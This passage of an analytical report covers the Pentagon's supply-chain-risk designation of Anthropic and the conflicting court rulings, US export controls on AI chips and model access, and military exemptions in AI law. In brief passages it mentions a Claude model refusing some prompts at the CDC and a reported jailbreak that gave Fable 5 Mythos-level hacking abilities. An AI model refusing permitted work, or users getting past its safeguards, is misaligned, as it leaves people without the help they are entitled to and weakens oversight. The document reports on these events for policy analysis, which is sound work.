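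Lin later pointed out the contradiction between treating Claude as essential to national security and treating it as a threat. Hegseth's two threats make more sense if he mainly feared losing access to it. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes defence leaders realising that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose it. A supplier can be both essential and unreliable, but that is a better reason to find a second supplier than to accuse the first of endangering the country.

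On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He added that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The directives and the designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it did not help during that period, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

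A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was ordering the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also wrote that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll office, or a cloud company with a Pentagon contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

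The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designations, one under each statute, the next day, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

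Agencies quickly obeyed Trump's post. The Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services stopped using Claude, and State Department staff received a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". On 9 March, Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts.

### Judge Lin's ruling

In the California case, Lin blocked the ban and the § 3252 designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She issued her final ruling on 27 August, deciding nearly every claim for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech and punished it without giving it a chance to respond. She also ruled that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as § 3252 defines one, that Hegseth had no authority to tell contractors to boycott it, and that most of the agencies that dropped Claude on Trump's orders had acted unlawfully.

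The free-speech claim depended on the government's motive. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then the government had to show that it would have done the same without them. Lin relied on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press in his memo as a reason to distrust it. By then the government had abandoned most of its technical case, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

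The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't accept this, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and never mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. That is good evidence, but Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February supports the government's account. He demanded that Anthropic accept new contract terms, not that it stop talking to journalists, and he would presumably have dropped the threat if Amodei had signed. Anthropic's refusal and the publicity both seem to have angered officials, and it is hard to tell what they would have done about the refusal alone.

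Lin did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She wrote that it was free to choose its supplier, and the March injunction had already allowed it to switch suppliers by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The § 4713 case went to Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war.

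On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's position, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Henderson dissented.

The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. Lin had accepted evidence that Anthropic can't update a delivered Claude model, only train a new one to replace it. The difference between updating and replacing a model is smaller in practice than it looks, because a customer who wants the newest model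 must still accept the developer's training.

Most of the disagreement about the law comes from the wording of the two statutes.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of harms | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
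| In force in early December 2026 | No | Yes |

According to the company's summary of the ruling, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and so focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Someone might "manipulate" a system for good reasons, whereas it is difficult to "subvert" one without bad intentions.

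The wording can't fully explain the different rulings, because the courts also disagreed on other questions. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit found no retaliation. Lin also held that the Pentagon's errors in skipping steps in the process were harmful, while the D.C. majority thought that giving Anthropic a hearing first would not have changed Hegseth's mind. The majority seems to have been much more willing than Lin to trust a defence secretary's judgement in wartime. The judges' backgrounds explain only some of this. Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who sided with Anthropic.

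On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thinks this one is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

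Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. But Hegseth can't enforce his order that defence contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to check for direct and indirect uses of Claude and to be careful about what they certify.

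### The arguments for each side

The government's case is stronger than Hegseth's post suggested. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

As an example of the problem, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If missiles are approaching and only an autonomous system can react fast enough, no commander wants to call a company first. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. He treated the offer of an exception as a concession, but a commander could reasonably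 see it as a veto.

Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and that nobody had explained why these tests would miss a hidden bias. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the tests could miss one, which gives the government a reply. Michael was right that buyers can't fully inspect a model, but this is true of every AI company's models, and the Pentagon designated only the company that had argued with it.

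Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon never needed the designation. It could have ended the contract and bought from another company, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. Anthropic had asked for restrictions that the Pentagon had accepted since it began using Claude, and it could not switch off a model after delivering it. Two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael was still trying to sign a contract with it, which suggests that he did not really expect sabotage.

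The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" also has no obvious limit. Every AI developer arranges and controls how its model behaves, and nearly every software licence forbids something. Under this reading, a future secretary who disliked the clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons in OpenAI's Pentagon contract could designate the company over them. Courts might still block a designation that had no plausible security reason, but the supplier would suffer the damage before it could sue.

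### What happened to Claude and to Anthropic

The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude at once. According to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In a memo of 5 March, its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove the company's products. The department missed that deadline. Vincent reports that on 10 September Michael expected the removal to be finished by the end of the month, but the Pentagon has not publicly confirmed that it was.

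On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael went on CNBC. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying, "They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War." He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is most of what the Pentagon's suppliers do. But the court record shows that Anthropic had offered to drop everything except its two limits. He may have been thinking of the company's terms for ordinary customers, which apply to many defence contractors. When the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he ruled out "war activities" and supply-chain work, but not other uses.

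The financial damage was much smaller than Anthropic had feared. The company had told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defence-related customers. More than a hundred corporate customers asked about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But Harris and Cho report that its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and that Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the US the day after Hegseth's post.

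These figures don't show that a company can safely ignore such a ban. Lin suspended the broadest measures after 27 days, so nobody knows how many of Anthropic's customers would have left if Hegseth's boycott had lasted. A smaller developer that depended on cloud companies with Pentagon contracts might not have survived that long.

In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work on AI at major companies wrote that the government's actions against Anthropic would discourage experts from openly discussing the technology's dangers. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment.

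### A refusal without a seizure

Hibbard's prediction came partly true. Anthropic, a private developer, refused the government's terms, and the president threatened its managers with criminal consequences. The government punished the company and bought from others that accepted the terms, but it did not take over Anthropic's project.

The Pentagon had little to gain from seizing Claude. It already had working copies, and only a contract stopped it from using them as it liked. It also had time to replace them, and a growing number of companies were willing to help. A seizure would have given it the current model but led to a lawsuit, and the next model depended on researchers who could resign.

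None of these conditions would necessarily hold for an AGI. If one project were far ahead, the government could not buy a similar system from a rival, and Shulman and Armstrong's argument that states would want to control it would be much stronger. Anthropic came closest to this position in February, when Claude was the only model in the military's most sensitive systems and Hegseth threatened to use the DPA. He did not carry out the threat, perhaps because xAI and OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified systems, or because his lawyers doubted that it would work. If the new suppliers were the reason, a company without competitors could not expect the government to hold back in the same way.

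The government's treatment of Mythos, Anthropic's later model for finding software vulnerabilities, hints at how it acts when it wants something it can't easily get elsewhere. The National Security Agency began using the model in April, according to news reports cited by Lin, while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Apart from 18 days of export controls in June, the government mostly sought access by negotiating. The evidence is limited, though, because Mythos was a better tool for only one kind of work, and its owner could not have used it to take over the world.

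The dispute also differs from Yudkowsky's story about a military sponsor because the company, rather than the AI, objected. The closest case to a refusal by the AI came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the record contains no complaint about how they handled it. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as a reason not to trust the company. SecurityWeek quotes Michael as saying he wanted a supplier of autonomous systems to be "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle."

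Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can treat the training that leads a model to object as a security risk. A developer that wants to sell to the Pentagon now has a reason to train that behaviour out of its models before anyone complains. If it does, the Pentagon won't need to change the model itself. Yudkowsky instead expected a sponsor's staff to override an AI's objections after it made them.

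The courts restrained the government, but slowly. Lin took almost four weeks to suspend the ban and six months to strike it down, and the D.C. Circuit case is still open after nine months. Truman held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. That was soon enough for the owners to get their mills back. But in the kind of hard takeoff many people on SL4 expected, a government that seized the leading project could have a superintelligence before any court ruled.

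## Export controls on AI chips and models

In June 2026, while Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon, a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to switch off its two newest models for every customer within hours. The department relied on export-control law, which the United States has long used to keep weapons technology from foreign enemies and has used since 2022 to limit China's supply of AI chips. Export controls resemble the chip limits Hibbard proposed in 2003, except that they restrict foreigners and not the government's own use.

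### How a control works

Export controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, start from a list. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps this list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company that wants to send servers full of Nvidia H200 chips to Malaysia first finds the item's classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It then looks up whether items with that number need a licence for Malaysia. Next, it checks the customer against the government's blacklists and asks what the servers will be used for, because some buyers and uses require a licence even when the country rule does not.

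If the sale needs a licence and no exception covers it, the company applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense. Under a "presumption of denial", the application will almost certainly fail. Under "case-by-case" review, officials consider the application on its merits and may approve it with conditions.

Whether a buyer needs an export licence can depend more on where its parent company is based than on where the buyer is. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes June guidance that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. A Malaysian-owned company in the same location did not, in practice, need one until November.

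An export can take place entirely within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country.

Published information and university research intended for publication are largely exempt. A paper on a new training method can be sent to any country, as can a model whose weights anyone may download. In one odd result of the exemption, the State Department ruled in 1994 that a cryptography textbook could be exported freely but that a floppy disk with the same source code needed a licence.

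Much of the American list, though not the entries for AI chips, comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has met since 1996 to agree which conventional arms and dual-use goods to control. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Any member, including Russia, can block a change, so agreeing on new entries has been difficult since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The European Union's dual-use regulation, last rewritten in 2021, combines the Wassenaar lists and others into one list for all member states. National authorities issue the licences, and can also require one for an unlisted item that might go to military use in a country under an arms embargo.

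### How the rules measure a chip

The main US measure for chips is "total processing performance" (TPP), which dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. Manufacturers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so TPP is usually the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

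Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 performs 989 trillion, which gives 15,824. Any chip designed for data centres needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and the H200's is more than three times that.

Slower chips may also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power by using more of them. The rules measure this density by dividing a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by its area in square millimetres. They cover chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside both categories. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of about 2.9 is 0.3 below the 3.2 threshold.

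A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the limit Hibbard guessed at in 2003. The H200's speed is within about 1% of his figure.

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) therefore used both measures in a January 2026 rule. For exports to China, the rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeded both limits.

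| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review for China since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### From the first ban to the H200 sales

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022. They applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. BIS closed that loophole a year later, and Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the revised rules.

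In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), close allies could buy chips fairly freely, and countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Each country in between had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

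On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the money going to the US government. Under the January rule, a laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and buyers may not use them for military purposes. The law firm Pillsbury notes that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on chips that enter the country on their way to customers elsewhere.

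Sales of H200s to China were slow at first. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Sales soon rose, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from them in the three months to October, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. At around $27,000 per chip, a Reuters figure cited in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*, that would be about 90,000 chips.

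By 11 May, BIS had approved far more, clearing 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Even if all the approved chips were H200s, which have the lower TPP of the two, they would total nearly 14 billion TPP, more than 17 times the quota the Diffusion Rule would have given a middle-tier country such as India.

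Over 30% of the approved chips were for four firms on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, but Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not formally on it when BIS approved their licences.

The ban on military use has not been fully effective either. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with deep ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. It also describes a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, Nvidia had shown the proposed licence conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, and he passed their position on to US agencies. The Commerce Department replied that it routinely discusses conditions with applicants and that these conditions had protected national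 security.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had halted its AI chip sales to China. Chief executive Jensen Huang had resigned shortly before, amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for possible smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that these older chips needed no further limits. At the start of December 2026, US policy still allowed H200 sales to China case by case, but Nvidia was not making any.

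### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could often rent access to them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

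Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This equals about 750 H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work across linked sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with exceptions for US companies.

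The exporter has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't give enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS also claims that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023 and tells companies to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and they seem even weaker than that given BIS's earlier advice. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

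### Controls on model weights

A country that can't get the chips to train a model might obtain the finished model instead. Its weights fit on a few disks, and a copy works as well as the original. The Diffusion Rule therefore created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending them abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies from allied countries.

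A developer with 100,000 H200s, running at 40% of their peak speed, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about a month. A Chinese company can now rent 750 H200s before the data centre's supplier needs a licence, and at the same speed those would take more than ten years to reach that total.

BIS exempted models with published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign army could download the better model anyway. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing its model's weights, which would also give the model to the people the control was meant to exclude. Training computation is also a crude measure of danger, because better methods let later developers get the same abilities with less computation.

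The control on model weights, 4E091, never had any effect. The administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule deleted 4E091. No classification now covers model weights as such, but the government has found another way to restrict a model.

### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. At the same time, it gave a small group of cyber-defenders Mythos 5, a model of the same class with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everybody.

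The government cited national security without giving specifics. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found what the government considered a way to give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It thought applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

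Exporters call this type of letter an "is informed" letter, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. In it, BIS privately tells a company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't restrict. Just Security notes that BIS has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* cites two legal bases for this letter: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and section 744.22 of the EAR, which deals with foreign military intelligence. That focus makes section 744.22 an awkward basis for cutting off people such as a British nurse or Anthropic's own engineers.

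It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The weights stayed on its servers, and users abroad received only answers to their prompts. If renting out a chip was not an export, using one to answer a question is hard to call an export. The government could reply that Mythos's answers may contain a working method of breaking into a network, which is technology in the ordinary sense. No court considered the question because Anthropic complied and the order was short-lived.

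Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out a case for the government. It argues that export law has always covered software and technical knowledge, and that officials who believe a model can leak dangerous abilities to foreigners should stop the leak before examining the evidence. A few days' delay could indeed be harmful with a tool that finds ways into computer networks. But this justifies a short emergency order better than a secret one, since the government could have published its reasons without publishing the jailbreak.

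On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that by then Anthropic had added safeguards against the weakness Amazon had found and had committed to working with the government on security assessments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no law requires a developer to get approval for a model.

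### Whether the controls slow China down

The demand for licences suggests that the chip controls made a difference. Chinese companies would be unlikely to seek millions of H200s, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest, if they had enough good alternatives. The rental business in Southeast Asia is evidence that the controls hurt these companies, but also that they could get around them.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its central estimate. The range is wide because the estimate depends on patchy reports and assumptions about how many shipments went undetected. Megaspeed alone reportedly arranged $12 billion of Nvidia purchases, and investigators are still trying to establish whether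 any of the chips reached China.

Chinese developers have also done a lot with limited hardware. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A few months earlier, it had put the average lag of open-weight models from all countries at about three months. The two figures are hard to reconcile because many of the best open models are Chinese, so both are best treated as rough estimates.

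These comparisons can't show how far China would have got without the controls. They also concern published models, and the chip shortage may matter more for running models than for training them. A country with fewer chips can serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents at once, even if its best model is nearly as good as its rivals'. That would limit an army that wanted thousands of copies working on military research.

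Export controls on model weights are useful for roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. If a foreign laboratory will publish a comparable model within a few months, a government that keeps a closed model at home gains little more than those months. That is a minor advantage in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff a few months could be decisive.

### Foreign armies and home developers

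In 2000, Poley feared that armed forces would set machines to work on military science day and night. Chip controls make this harder for the Chinese armed forces but do not restrain the American ones, which need no export licence for what they use at home. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU regulation do not restrain their members' own forces either. Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that restrictions on AI would slow companies before armies, and export law does this within the United States. He also expected restrictions to slow liberal democracies before their rivals, which was wrong at least for export controls.

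American developers are also more exposed to government control than they might seem. In June the government decided who could use Anthropic's models until the company had met its concerns, though it did not take the models or tell Anthropic what to build. The Pentagon had wanted fewer restrictions on Claude in February, and the Commerce Department wanted stronger ones on Fable in June. A developer can't satisfy both just by being more or less cautious. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, so a company has fewer grounds to sue over them than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

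The threat of controls can be enough to influence a company. That same month, according to Gold, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to take the request seriously, but it objected to making this kind of process permanent.

Others in government want to use the same powers for different ends. The 25% charge gives the Treasury a share of sales to China, the country the controls are meant to slow down. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler pressed his staff to approve licences faster. BIS's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is unusual in stating that the Treasury and the National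 Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Hibbard trusted elected government to regulate AI, but he did not discuss what happens when officials disagree about whether to sell the chips.

Supporters can still argue that slowing a rival makes the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's precautions are limited by its lead, so a leader with a capability of 1.6 could take full precautions if controls held its rival at 0.6 instead of 1.2. But enmity raises the risk in the same model, and a country cut off from chips may become more hostile. It may also spend more on making its own chips, which would eventually make the controls useless.

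The benefit of export controls also depends on the leader spending its extra time on safety, which export law doesn't require. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead, and its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, can buy as many American chips as they can afford.

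## International commitments and national-security exemptions

Export controls restrict what foreign armies can get. A state could restrict its own army by applying its ordinary AI law to defence or by making promises to other states, but the main AI laws exempt defence and nearly all the promises are voluntary.

### How civil AI law leaves defence out

The European Union adopted its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, in 2024. Article 2 excludes AI systems that people sell, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The article also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 but kept both exclusions.

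The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The first signatories included the EU, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. The treaty is meant to bind the states that ratify it, but it excludes "matters relating to national defence". States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Nobody can go to court under the treaty to enforce that condition, though people in Europe can still take their governments to the European Court of Human Rights under an older one.

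The United States has no general AI law, so its national-security exemption appears in the rules for federal agencies. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, keep a person overseeing it, and offer people a way to appeal. The memo exempts national security systems, such as classified networks, which come under the White House memorandum of June 2026.

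The United Nations General Assembly likewise limited its first general resolution on AI, in March 2024, to the "non-military domain", and set the same limit on the scientific panel on AI that it created in 2025.

### The same model in a hospital and an army

Suppose a company sells software, built on its own general-purpose model, that decides which patients get a scarce treatment. A public hospital in Spain buys it, and the Spanish army buys it for wounded soldiers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives this kind of medical decision as an example of a high-risk use, so both the company and the hospital have duties. The army has far fewer, and if the company makes a separate version only for armies, most of its duties for that version disappear too.

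| Duty under the EU AI Act | Hospital | Army, same product | Army-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller shows before sale that the software meets the Act's requirements | Yes | Yes, because hospitals also buy it | No |
| User assigns a competent person to oversee it | Yes | No | No |
| User assesses its effect on fundamental rights | Yes | No | No |
| User tells patients that AI helps decide about them, and explains decisions if asked | Yes | No | No |
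| Developer documents the underlying model and, if it is among the most advanced, reduces systemic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also sells the model to civilians |

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act sets out how to interpret the Act's military exclusion. A product sold for both civilian and military purposes has to comply with the Act, but an army's military use of it is exempt. The army therefore gets software that has passed the civilian checks, but has no duty under the Act to supervise it. If the army later used the software on civilians after an earthquake, even temporarily, it would have to comply as a hospital would.

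The last row is less certain. The exclusion mentions only AI systems, and the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. Selling to an army therefore shouldn't release a developer from its duties for a model that civilians also use. A model built only for a defence ministry would probably be exempt from those duties.

The difference has little practical effect for now, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

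### The case for the exemptions and the critics' answer

EU lawmakers defended the exclusion mainly on grounds of sovereignty. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the recital calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force. The recital also mentions the operational needs of security work, which include secrecy. The Act requires sellers to enter high-risk systems in a public database, and an entry for a targeting system might help an enemy work out how to fool it. Governments can also argue that armed forces already answer to ministers, parliaments and military courts, and are bound by the law of war.

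Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* questions whether the exemption is as clear as it looks, because national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. The Act applies when police scan faces at a demonstration to find a violent offender, but it may not apply when an intelligence agency uses the same cameras to scan the same crowd for a terrorist. The article also argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that a government can't escape EU law just by citing national security when it orders telephone companies to hand over customers' data. A future ruling might therefore narrow the exemption for private companies that do security work.

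Secrecy is a weak reason for a complete exemption. The EU AI Act already puts police and migration systems in a closed part of its database that only supervisors can see, and a similar register could list military systems. The Biden administration's 2024 framework also required agencies to assess and test some national-security uses of AI, so agencies can carry out such duties in secret. Independent oversight varies by country, and in the United States the officials who must follow the rules can often rewrite or waive them.

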